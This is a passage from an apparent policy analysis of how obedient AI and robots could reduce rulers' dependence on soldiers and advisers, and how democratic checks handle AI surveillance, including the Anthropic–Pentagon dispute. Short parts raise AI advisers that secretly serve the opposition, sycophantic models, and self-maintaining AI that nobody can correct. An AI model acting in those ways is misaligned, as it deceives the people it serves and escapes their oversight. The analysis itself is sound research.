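Every ruler depends on officials who run the country, advisers who know what is going on, allies who could plot but don't, and armed men like those who kept Iran's government in power in January 2026. Amodei and Forethought both fear that powerful AI could do this work without refusing. By late 2026, robots carried many of the Ukrainian army's supplies and sometimes attacked without soldiers beside them, but no government had replaced the police and troops who control its own people with machines. The effect of doing so would depend on what the police and troops do for the ruler now and on who would control the machines.

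### Why rulers need a coalition

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) uses selectorate theory, which describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders can reward this coalition with private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, or spend on public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law.

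Suppose a leader has $1,000, enough to provide a public good worth $20 to each person. A leader who depends on a coalition of 10 people can instead pay each member $100, which they will prefer. With a coalition of 100, the payments shrink to $10 each, so the members prefer the public good. Now suppose AI does the work of 60 of those 100 people. The leader can pay the other 40 members $25 each and no longer has a reason to provide the public good.

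A smaller coalition is also easier to keep loyal. A challenger can promise the leader's supporters a place in his own coalition, but he may drop them once he has won. In the model, a defector's chance of getting a place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate (W/S). If the coalition has 100 members and the selectorate 200, that chance is 50 percent. If AI cut the coalition to 10 and the selectorate stayed the same, it would be 5 percent, and most supporters would hesitate to defect.

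*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, doubts that these concepts are useful in autocracies without effective formal rules for replacing a leader. The model also gives each coalition member equal weight. This would poorly fit a government run with AI, where one engineer with access to the system might matter more than a thousand party members.

Rulers need some cooperation from the wider public too. Davidson mentions on AXRP that soldiers who had seized power in Ghana later gave it up because discontent was widespread. He also points out that a leader who wants to remove the checks on his power has to give his supporters a plausible justification. AI officials would not need such a justification.

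Allies also want to know that the ruler won't turn on them later. Beatriz Magaloni, in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that ruling parties and elections can make the ruler's promises to share power credible. Boix and Svolik (2009) find that politburos and councils help by letting the allies see what the ruler is doing. But these bodies only work while the allies could plausibly rebel. Rulers abandon the bodies when power shifts markedly in their own favour, as it would if they had an army that obeyed only them.

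### Armies that remove or abandon a ruler

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In Zimbabwe, for example, the army ended Robert Mugabe's 37 years in power, as Day and Khisa recount in *Rethinking Civil-Military Relations in Africa*. A ruler can keep the army weak, but then a foreign enemy or a rebellion may defeat him.

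McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual version of this logic is flawed, because a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a general values his present position at 0.3 and ruling the country at 1. A coup attempt lowers the value of his outcome by 0.1 and succeeds half the time, and he loses everything if the enemy later wins.

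| Enemy | Chance that the army defeats it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.30 | Coup |
| Strong | 33% | 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.33 − 0.1 = 0.07 | Loyalty |

The ruler can therefore safely fund a strong army against a strong enemy. The army becomes a danger to him when it knows more about the enemy than he does, because he may then pay for a large army when the enemy is weak. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's knowledge approaches the army's. AI that gave a ruler his own reliable intelligence about the enemy could thus make his army less dangerous to him, even if it replaced no soldiers.

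Soldiers can also betray a ruler by refusing to put down an uprising, which Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, distinguishes from staging a coup. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to save the ruler. A competent army reliably fights for the ruler only when the opposition is radical enough to threaten the whole elite. Obedient machines would not hold back because they expected to outlast the ruler. They would therefore prevent refusals more completely than coups, which the people controlling the machines could still attempt.

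Generals can also push a ruler towards violence. Inkstick Media describes a study of 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006, by Christian Davenport and two colleagues. It found that leaders who responded to dissent with less repression than expected were more vulnerable to coups, while those who used far more than expected were more vulnerable to revolution. A ruler with a robot army would no longer need to shoot protesters to satisfy his generals. But he would also have less reason to fear a revolution, and that fear now discourages him from using even more violence.

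### When soldiers refuse

In most dictatorships, the police and security agencies handle everyday repression. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) argues that these forces don't have enough people to stop tens of thousands of protesters, so the army is the last resort. The paper compares several armies during the Arab uprisings of 2011, including those of Tunisia and Syria.

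Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had kept his army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed the police, General Rachid Ammar defied an order to help the police, and Ben Ali fled. In Syria, the army had dominated politics since 1970, and the ruling Assad family had favoured fellow Alawites, members of a minority sect, for important security posts. Officers had reason to fear that all Alawites would fall with the regime, so they fought for it.

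The main difference was what the officers stood to lose. Tunisia's army had few privileges to defend and no record of routine repression to answer for. A survey of forty mass protests against dictators between 1946 and 2014, summarised by Saylor Academy, similarly found that the type of regime and the army's record of human rights abuses largely explained whether soldiers attacked the protesters or abandoned the ruler.

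The rank of the person who refuses also matters. On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian received orders to send about 15,000 Chinese soldiers to Beijing, where protesters had occupied Tiananmen Square. According to the court-martial transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he refused to lead them because "good people and bad people are mixed together". But he passed the order on and told his superiors they could dismiss him. The army went in without him. Soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*.

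Sometimes an official cancels the order before any soldier has to refuse. On 9 October 1989, at least 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, East Germany, where 8,000 security forces were waiting. DW's *Revolutionary road* quotes a pastor who recalled the fear of "a Chinese solution". Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* recounts that the police chief suggested a retreat. The country's leader, Erich Honecker, could not come to the phone, so the acting local party secretary revoked the order. If the force had been automated and only Honecker could recall it, the order would have stood in his absence.

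### An illustration of obedience

A simple model shows how much automation might help a ruler. Suppose an order succeeds only if all 20 units obey, and each unit has a 5 percent chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, the order has about a 36 percent chance of success (0.95^20). If machines that always obey replace 16 of the units, only four can refuse, and the chance of success rises to about 81 percent (0.95^4).

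The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | 20 human units | 4 human units and 16 machine units |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 must obey; each human unit refuses 5% of the time | 36% | 81% |
| All 20 must obey; each human unit refuses 20% of the time | 1% | 41% |
| Any 16 are enough; each human unit refuses 5% of the time | Over 99% | 100% |
| Any 16 are enough, but one refusal makes all other human units refuse | 36% | 100% |
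| All 20 must obey, and the machines need five support teams that each refuse 5% of the time | 36% | 63% |

Automation makes the largest relative difference for the orders that soldiers find most shocking. If each unit has a 20 percent chance of refusing, an operation that needs 20 human units is almost certain to fail, but one that needs only four is fairly likely to succeed. Automation makes hardly any difference if the ruler has spare units and refusals don't spread. Beijing in 1989 resembled that case, since other officers could do Xu's job.

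When some soldiers refuse an order, others often follow, because soldiers watch each other to learn what is safe. Coup plotters exploit the same habit. Machines would not become more likely to refuse because others had. If there were enough machines to carry out the order alone, a mutiny among the remaining soldiers would no longer stop it.

Rulers can also reduce refusals by replacing people with other people. An article in Defense One (2024) imagines how mass firings might affect American officers. It assumes that willingness to resist anti-democratic orders would fall to 90 percent after the first round, and that officers who gave in once would not regain it. The article calls these assumptions "merely notional", but they illustrate why a refusal rate of 5 percent, or any other rate, may not last.

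Machines would bring new people into the chain of command, such as mechanics, remote operators and communications staff. These people would be further from the violence than a soldier facing a crowd, and might not know what the machines were about to do, so they would probably refuse orders less often. But they could resist in ways that are harder to detect, for instance by leaving a fault unrepaired.

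### How much coercion machines do now

Most of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, including supply runs, evacuations and combat (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*). A battalion commander estimated that robots handled about 80% of frontline logistics for one formation, the Third Army Corps (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026). The corps said it had regained 277 square kilometres in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive in which robots broke through Russian lines and cleared the way for infantry (The Cipher Brief, *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield*, 2026).

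Robots can sometimes attack without infantry support, but such attacks are not yet reliable. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones stopped the attack. Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots, so it can try again.

Russia's experience suggests that an army that loses its robots may quickly need people again. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that these losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. The figure of 4,000 is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff separately counted only 3,213 for the whole period since 2022.

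Unmanned vehicles replace people at the front more than people in the chain of command, since they usually still have a remote operator who could refuse an order. Ukraine turned to robots because it was short of soldiers, not because its soldiers were disobedient. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes an outnumbered army that increasingly uses machines to hold its front line.

An unarmed crowd would be much easier for robots to fight than the Russian army, because the crowd has no drones to destroy them. But arresting people is harder to automate than shooting at them, and a ruler who wants a working economy can't shoot everyone who protests. A robot army might therefore be able to crush an uprising years before robots could do ordinary police work.

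In policing, AI has mostly taken over finding and selecting people, as in Xinjiang, while officers still make the arrests. Even without robots, this can give people fewer chances to refuse orders. Analysts who approve a target within seconds, as some reportedly did with the Lavender targeting system, have little time to develop doubts. But someone still has to carry out the decision, and that person may see that the suspect is a child or a neighbour.

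### Loyal but incompetent advisers

Rulers depend on advisers as well as enforcers. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) offers a formal model of why entrenched dictators often get bad advice.

1. A ruler doesn't know whether he is vulnerable, so he appoints an adviser to find out.
2. If he is vulnerable, he needs a safe but costly policy. A risky policy costs nothing, but he will lose power if he chooses it while vulnerable.
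3. Some advisers would do well under the opposition. A competent one who sees that the ruler is vulnerable can tell him he is safe and help to bring him down.
4. An incompetent adviser can't be sure the opposition would win, so betrayal is a bad bet for him.

A ruler who represses his opponents has more to lose if he is overthrown, because his successor has more reason to execute someone who would be dangerous if he returned. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty when he chooses advisers, and appoints less competent ones. He gets worse information and makes worse decisions, even if he is entirely rational. Egorov and Sonin call the result an "informational bubble". They note that President Vladimir Putin gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and ignored expert advice on Ukraine unless it fully supported the invasion.

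McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers need to choose incompetent people. In their model, a ruler does better to appoint a competent general and give him fewer resources. That may work for a general, who needs troops and weapons for a coup, but an adviser can do harm with information alone.

AI could remove the trade-off between loyalty and competence, because it has no career to pursue under the opposition. The next table applies Egorov and Sonin's set-up to invented numbers. In this example, the ruler is vulnerable 20 percent of the time, and a disloyal adviser hides half of the dangers he detects.

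| Adviser | Accuracy | Hides dangers? | Chance that the ruler falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent official with ties to the opposition | 90% | Half the time | 11% |
| Loyal but incompetent official | 60% | No | 8% |
| AI with good data | 90% | No | 2% |
| AI that relies on officials' false reports | 60% | No | 8% |
| AI that secretly serves the opposition | 90% | Half the time | 11% |

Whether a real ruler would get the 2 percent depends partly on his data. An AI given only officials' falsified reports will repeat their errors. It could do better with evidence that doesn't come from officials, such as satellite images, payment records and private messages. The surveillance that helps a ruler find his opponents could therefore also help him detect when his officials are lying.

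The ruler also has to want the truth. AI models trained to please their users tend to agree with them, and an official who must answer for a model's unwelcome forecasts has a good reason to adjust the model. The dictator in Egorov and Sonin's theory would follow good advice if he could trust his adviser. But if Putin rejected his experts because he had already made up his mind, better AI would mainly have given him more persuasive arguments for invading.

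AI advice would probably help a cautious ruler more than an overconfident one. The public might also gain, because some dictators' mistakes are catastrophic. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, an attempt at rapid industrialisation, led to mass famine. But a ruler who makes fewer mistakes may also stay in power longer.

### The people who control the model

Egorov and Sonin argue that relying on someone's private information in effect means sharing power with that person. An AI adviser would move this power from the ministers who used to brief the ruler to the people who train the model, choose its data and can change its instructions.

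Security agencies already have a similar advantage. *Preventive Repression* (2018), a formal model of the agencies that stop opponents from organising, shows how these agencies can use political influence to take some of the ruler's gains from power. An agency that ran both the surveillance system and the robots would have even more influence. Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are developing a related theory about subordinates who try to replace the ruler through a coup.

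A ruler could respond with old methods for preventing coups, such as appointing relatives, dividing control among competing agencies or having one team watch another. But dividing control lets more people refuse an order, which is the problem he bought the machines to solve. If he concentrates control instead, fewer people can betray him, but each of them becomes far more dangerous. Twenty generals who want to overthrow him must find and trust each other, whereas an engineer who can change the software of 16 robot units needs no allies in those units.

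A ruler could escape this choice only if he could check the AI himself or rely on AI that nobody else could secretly alter. Few rulers have the expertise to check it, and if a second AI inspected the first, he would have to trust the second one's developers. Powerful AI might eventually maintain itself and detect attempts to tamper with it. The ruler's safety would then depend on whether the AI shared his goals, and no general or engineer would be left to correct it if it didn't.

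### Different rulers, different dependence

The next table is inferred from these theories, since no regime has automated its army or police.

| Regime | Who can refuse or remove the ruler now | What obedient AI would change | Likely new guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist | Relatives, bodyguards and hand-picked officers | He could stop paying many of them | His technicians, or a foreign supplier |
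| Party | The politburo, regional party leaders and the army | The leader could overrule the party | The agency that runs the AI |
| Military | Fellow officers and their troops | Troops' refusals would matter less, but rival officers would still matter | The officer who commands the machines |
| Weak state with militias | Militia leaders with their own fighters | Little, unless the government can maintain the machines | A supplier, or a militia that buys its own |
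| Democracy | Officials and soldiers who must obey the law | An illegal order would meet fewer people who could refuse it | Whoever sets the AI's instructions |

Among autocracies, party regimes probably have the most to lose, since a leader with sole control of a robot army could ignore the politburo. Party leaders could prevent this by insisting on joint control early, but each of them has an incentive to let someone else take the risk of objecting.

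AI would mainly reduce a personalist ruler's dependence on enforcers and advisers. Such rulers tend to value loyalty over competence, so they have the most to gain from advice that doesn't come from a potential rival. In a military regime, the generals would probably compete for command of the AI systems, since the winner could dismiss the others.

A ruler who depends on militias would have trouble protecting the machines meant to replace them. Vandals took the batteries and solar panels from Abuja's cameras and could do the same to robots. A government that can't prevent this will also struggle to protect a drone depot. It could hire a foreign company to run the machines, but the company's home government might then be able to switch them off.

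A democracy that replaced officials with AI only to save money could still lose people who would refuse illegal orders. AI built to follow the law might refuse such orders more consistently than people who fear for their jobs, but only if the person giving the orders couldn't change its instructions.

### Where the privileges go

One way to test whether AI frees rulers from the people they depend on is to see whether they still pay for their soldiers' loyalty. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan or emperor might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Svolik compares the businesses run by the armies of Egypt and Syria to the gifts that Roman emperors gave their guards. If a ruler automated his forces, cut his officers' privileges and stayed in power for years, that would be good evidence that he no longer needed those officers.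 If he paid the same money to engineers and the heads of security agencies, he would depend on them instead.

An uprising in which troops refused orders would be a more direct test. If they stayed in their barracks and machines cleared the streets anyway, the ruler would have overcome the kind of disloyalty that brought down Ben Ali. Researchers would need to know how many operators and mechanics took part, and whether any of them could have stopped the operation. Until then, Ukraine's army could supply useful figures, such as how many people each robot mission needs and how that number changes as the software improves.

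The question about advice is easier to study. Researchers could give AI models a mix of accurate reports and reports that officials had falsified, tell them what the ruler hopes to hear, and measure how often the models still warn him of danger. They could then use leaked government records to check whether rulers who received such warnings acted on them or asked for a different model.

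## Do democratic checks stop misuse by the government?

Soldiers and officials who refuse orders are the last obstacle to an abusive government. In a democracy, judges, legislators, journalists and voters should step in earlier. Research on repression suggests that democracy restrains governments, but most of this research measures torture and killing, not surveillance.

In *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007), the political scientist Christian Davenport compared 137 countries from 1976 to 1996. Governments tortured and killed fewer people where many citizens voted and parties genuinely competed. Other features of democracy had less consistent effects, which is a reason to doubt that courts and legislatures will be the main restraint on how governments use AI.

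Davenport also found that violent conflict can outweigh the benefit. National averages may also hide what happens to minorities. Tilly found them unprotected in every formal democracy he knew of.

Partial democracies may be no safer than autocracies. Davenport and David Armstrong reported in 2004 that more democracy made no visible difference to repression until a country passed a threshold, after which repression fell steadily. Other researchers, starting with Helen Fein in 1995, found the most killing in countries between full autocracy and full democracy, perhaps because their governments face organised opponents but few effective checks. These studies used scales other than V-Dem's, so they don't show the V-Dem score at which the protection begins.

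This research scored governments on physical harm, so one that tracked every protester without hurting anyone would have scored well. Elections may also restrain killing better than spying. A leader who expects voters to punish a massacre has a reason to avoid one, but voters can't punish surveillance they don't know about.

### What each check has done so far

The following table shows one case for each check, and whether the check discovered the problem, stopped it or reversed its effects.

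| Check | Case | Discovered? | Stopped? | Reversed? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Phone tracking without a warrant, United States | No | Yes, for later cases | No | 7 years |
| Legislature | Face-recognition vans, Britain | No | No, the police are getting more vans | No | 9 years from an error-prone trial to a promised law |
| Press and campaigners | Flock searches for protesters, United States | Yes | Only in part | No | About a year |
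| Elections | Mass surveillance, Mauritius | No, a leak did | Yes, according to the new prime minister | Unclear | 3 months after the vote |
| Federalism | Flock contracts, United States | No | In 214 cities and counties | No | 5 years, with a surge in 2026 |
| Procurement rules | SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Yes | Yes | Little to reverse | During the pilot |
| Supplier's terms | Anthropic's refusal, United States | No known misuse | The Pentagon used other suppliers | No | Hours |

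Courts can change a rule without helping the person who challenged it, as happened in the phone-tracking case. In 2011 the FBI obtained months of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for such records, but an appeals court still upheld his conviction because the agents had relied on the law at the time.

In the best-documented American failure, which predates today's AI, secrecy delayed democratic checks for almost twelve years. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was watching them. The public got proof of the bulk collection that June, when the contractor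 Edward Snowden leaked a secret court order. An appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it the next month.

Federalism can either limit or expand federal surveillance. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, argues that state and local governments can restrain it, but he also warns that when local police buy more surveillance equipment, federal agencies often get the data. Epstein works for the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which was campaigning for a state privacy law that had passed one chamber by February 2026.

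Procurement rules worked in Amsterdam because the city tested SlimmeCheck for harm to applicants, but most such rules protect the buyer. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an 18-month security vetting of the company and tests of each new model before the military uses it. Neither the vetting nor the tests cover how the military will use the model.

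### Face recognition at the Delhi protests

India offers some evidence of how democratic checks work after they have weakened. V-Dem reclassified it from a democracy to an electoral autocracy in 2021, but the governing party lost its parliamentary majority in 2024, and journalists and petitioners still challenge the police openly.

In May 2026, Indian authorities voided the results of the national medical entrance exam because someone had apparently leaked the questions. About 2.2 million students had competed for places. In June and July, tens of thousands of students gathered in Delhi to demand the education minister's resignation.

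*In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes a protest site in Delhi with AI-enabled cameras along the streets, drones overhead and a permanent surveillance tower. A police van with eight cameras compared faces with police databases in real time. The street cameras came from the city's "Safe City" project, which the government had promoted as a way to protect women. Delhi's police first acquired face recognition in 2018 to trace missing children, and by the end of 2019 they were using it on footage of protests.

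William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told Inzamam and Kar that police also detained students at a metro station, away from the protest. He said officers recognised them from footage by details such as their bags or masks. That sounds more like people reviewing video than face recognition, which works poorly on covered faces. This is only one student's account, but if he is right, the police were stopping people before they could protest, as Moscow police have done before holidays.

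The press discovered this surveillance almost immediately, partly because the police made little effort to hide it. Tharien thought the police wanted to intimidate students. Stopping the surveillance is harder. Kava and Karunakaran reported for The News Minute, an Indian news site, that a public interest case about it was before the Delhi High Court on 23 July, three days after police responded violently to a march on parliament. India has no law specifically on face recognition, so the judges would have to rely largely on the general right to privacy that the Supreme Court recognised in 2017.

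By then the police had collected the images. A ruling against the police would come too late for the students they had detained, but an order to delete the data could still protect others.

### Immigration enforcement and protesters in the United States

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses a Palantir app called ELITE. According to 404 Media reporting cited by Epstein, the app shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a score for how reliable their address is.

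Epstein's larger complaint is that the government uses similar data against people unconnected to immigration cases. He writes that federal agencies can track people at protests and while they peacefully observe ICE agents, and that software from Palantir and Babel Street flags criticism of the Trump administration as suspicious. He also cites a September 2025 presidential memorandum that told the Justice Department to investigate activists, civil society groups and donors, with a focus on the left.

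The government describes its aims differently. The memorandum's title refers to "domestic terrorism and organized political violence". In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, denied keeping a database of domestic terrorists but said it did monitor and investigate threats against, assaults on and obstruction of its officers. ICE also has legal authority to find people it may deport, and an app that estimates their addresses is an obvious way to do so.

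These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the department can have no list of "domestic terrorists" and still keep location records of people who film its agents. The main disagreement is over who counts as obstructing an officer, and only the agency's records could show how its staff apply the term. There is stronger evidence for ELITE than for the claim that software treats criticism as suspicious. Epstein makes that claim as an advocate for an organisation that is suing the administration.

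Journalists discovered ELITE, and the ACLU has responded with lawsuits and proposals for state laws. A state can forbid its own police to share data, but it can't order ICE to delete what it already has. The immigrants ICE looks for can't vote, and those who sue risk drawing attention to themselves. Citizens who protest have stronger rights, though Bondank (2026) argues in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that the law hasn't caught up with cameras that can track dissenters.

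### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides exchanged emails and draft contracts for three months.

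| Question | Pentagon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how the military uses AI? | The president and his appointees, within the law | The military, but the company won't supply Claude for two uses |
| Is existing law a sufficient limit on surveillance? | Yes, and contracts shouldn't add to it | No, because legislators wrote it before AI made mass analysis possible |
| Is Claude ready for lethal autonomous warfare? | Suppliers shouldn't decide this | No, it isn't reliable enough |
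| Could Anthropic interfere with an operation? | Yes, by disabling or altering the model | No, it has no access to a model after delivery |

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

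On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created with sabotage and espionage in mind. He also threatened to do almost the opposite, by using the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

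Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for some, and accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Within days, the government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

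In San Francisco, federal district judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures within a month and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The government's main justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which warned of hidden "backdoors" in Claude. According to the court, the government later backed away from this warning and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Michael had also emailed Amodei about a new contract the day after the designation, saying they were "very close". Lin concluded that the government was unlawfully punishing Anthropic for criticising it, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

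A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling 2–1 under a 2018 supply chain law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's opinions.

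The appeals judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The majority ruled that Anthropic's actions mattered, not its motives. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). She warned that any contractor prepared to enforce limits the Pentagon thought unreasonable could now count as a risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

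The two courts also described Claude differently. The appeals court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin found that only the contract banned the two disputed uses, and that Anthropic could neither enforce the ban technically nor see the military's prompts. Both descriptions can be right, because Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests whatever the contract permits.

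For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans on other agencies and contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

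### A check or a private veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The appeals court's majority similarly wrote that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates uncertainty if it supplies a critical system and keeps control over its lawful uses. Voters can remove a president who makes bad military decisions but have no such power over Amodei.

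However, the Pentagon could still act after losing a supplier, because a company's refusal to sell can block the government only if nobody else sells a comparable product. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Trump's order, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move away from Claude.

The timing of the company's decision also matters. If both sides know the terms in advance, the buyer can plan around them. But Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A company that answers such a call takes part in a particular military decision, which is closer to a veto. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

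OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, with safety systems that it runs itself. It says this lets it check that nobody uses the models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The contract forbids less than Anthropic's did, but OpenAI has more power to see and stop how its models are used. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, and The Intercept (2026) points out that the public has no proof they work.

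No public evidence shows that the Pentagon planned either use that Anthropic refused, so we cannot say that the refusal prevented an abuse. The refusal did inform voters and legislators that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limits beyond the law. Anthropic warns that the appeals ruling could let the government punish other companies that refuse its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the government does punish them, fewer suppliers will alert the public to such demands.

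Congress could settle much of the argument by writing the two limits into law, which would bind every supplier and have the authority of elected representatives. Amodei favours new legislation and possibly a constitutional amendment, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. A law would also apply where company terms don't. Palantir gives government customers access to Claude and also sells software to ICE. Anthropic's terms can limit what Palantir does with Claude, but not what ICE does with Palantir's other products.

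### Checks designed for slow abuse

Most democratic checks work best when abuse takes time and many people. An agency that wants to follow 10,000 critics without automation needs thousands of officers. Legislators have to approve the officers' salaries, and any officer might talk to a journalist. Epstein warns that automation removes this limit, because it lets the government monitor far more people than its staff could.

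A hundred analysts who each investigated 10 people a day would investigate about 180,000 people in the six months that Lin's court took to reach a judgment. Software that investigated a million people a day would cover 180 million in that time, more than half the population of the United States. A court that worked equally fast in both cases would prevent much less of the harm from the software.

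Warrants let a judge assess a request to track one suspect, but an agency might lawfully buy phone location data, download public posts and film a street without a warrant. A clerk could do little with so much material, but AI could combine it into a list of who attends which meetings. Amodei made a similar argument to the Pentagon when he wrote that AI allows surveillance that existing law does not address.

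To sue, people must also know what has happened to them. Anthropic found out from the president's social media post and could afford excellent lawyers. Someone selected by software for a tax audit may never learn why. If AI has replaced the analysts, there may also be no insider like Edward Snowden to reveal the programme.

AI could make the checks faster too. An auditor could use it to read all 12 million Flock searches that EFF obtained and flag those whose stated reason doesn't match any recorded crime. A judge could require an agency's software to report every search to the court the same day. But the auditor and the judge need access to the records, and a government that abuses its powers has a strong incentive to withhold them.

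### When democracy weakens and the equipment stays

Democratic erosion is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, legislatures and the press, often by leaders who won office fairly. It can change a threat model even when the technology stays the same. The US government held much the same databases before and after the country's V-Dem democracy score fell in 2025, but Congress and the press became less likely to stop or expose misuse of the data.

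This could happen through a contract that allows "all lawful uses". That phrase is a real limit where courts are independent and legislators update the law, but it permits much more if a government can reinterpret the law in secret or ignores rulings it dislikes. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. Limits on military AI will therefore depend more on the condition of American courts and Congress, and less on what each supplier negotiates.

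Democratic erosion usually weakens some checks before others. American voters could still remove a government that misused AI, but if the press were weaker, they would be less likely to hear about the misuse. Police in Delhi already had face recognition, acquired to find missing children, when they decided to use it on protesters.

Buyers can prepare for a worse future government by judging a system by what such a government could do with it. Deleting data after a few days is one of the more durable protections. A later government could change the rule and start collecting again, but it couldn't search records that had already been deleted. A promise to search old data only for serious crimes is much weaker, because a new government can break it as soon as it takes office.

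### How to test the checks

Almost everything known about misuse in democracies comes from cases that somebody discovered. Researchers can't tell whether checks prevent misuse or only expose it without also knowing about the misuse that went undetected.

Random audits could test whether strong courts and a free press prevent misuse of police systems. Independent auditors could draw searches at random from the complete logs of these systems in many places and count how many had no lawful purpose. If strong courts and a free press prevent misuse, places that have them should have fewer improper searches. If those places have just as many, but the public hears about more of them, the checks mostly expose misuse after the harm is done.

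In the United States, a ruling by one federal appeals court binds only some states, so researchers could use it as a natural experiment, comparing police searches on both sides of the boundary before and after the ruling. They could also record when each known misuse began, when it was discovered, when it stopped and when officials deleted the data. If AI lets misuse spread faster than the checks can respond, the number of people affected before discovery should rise over time, even if the delay stays the same.

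Classified systems are the hardest to test, because the auditors would need security clearances from the government they were auditing.

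## Does an autocracy's AI endanger people outside its borders?

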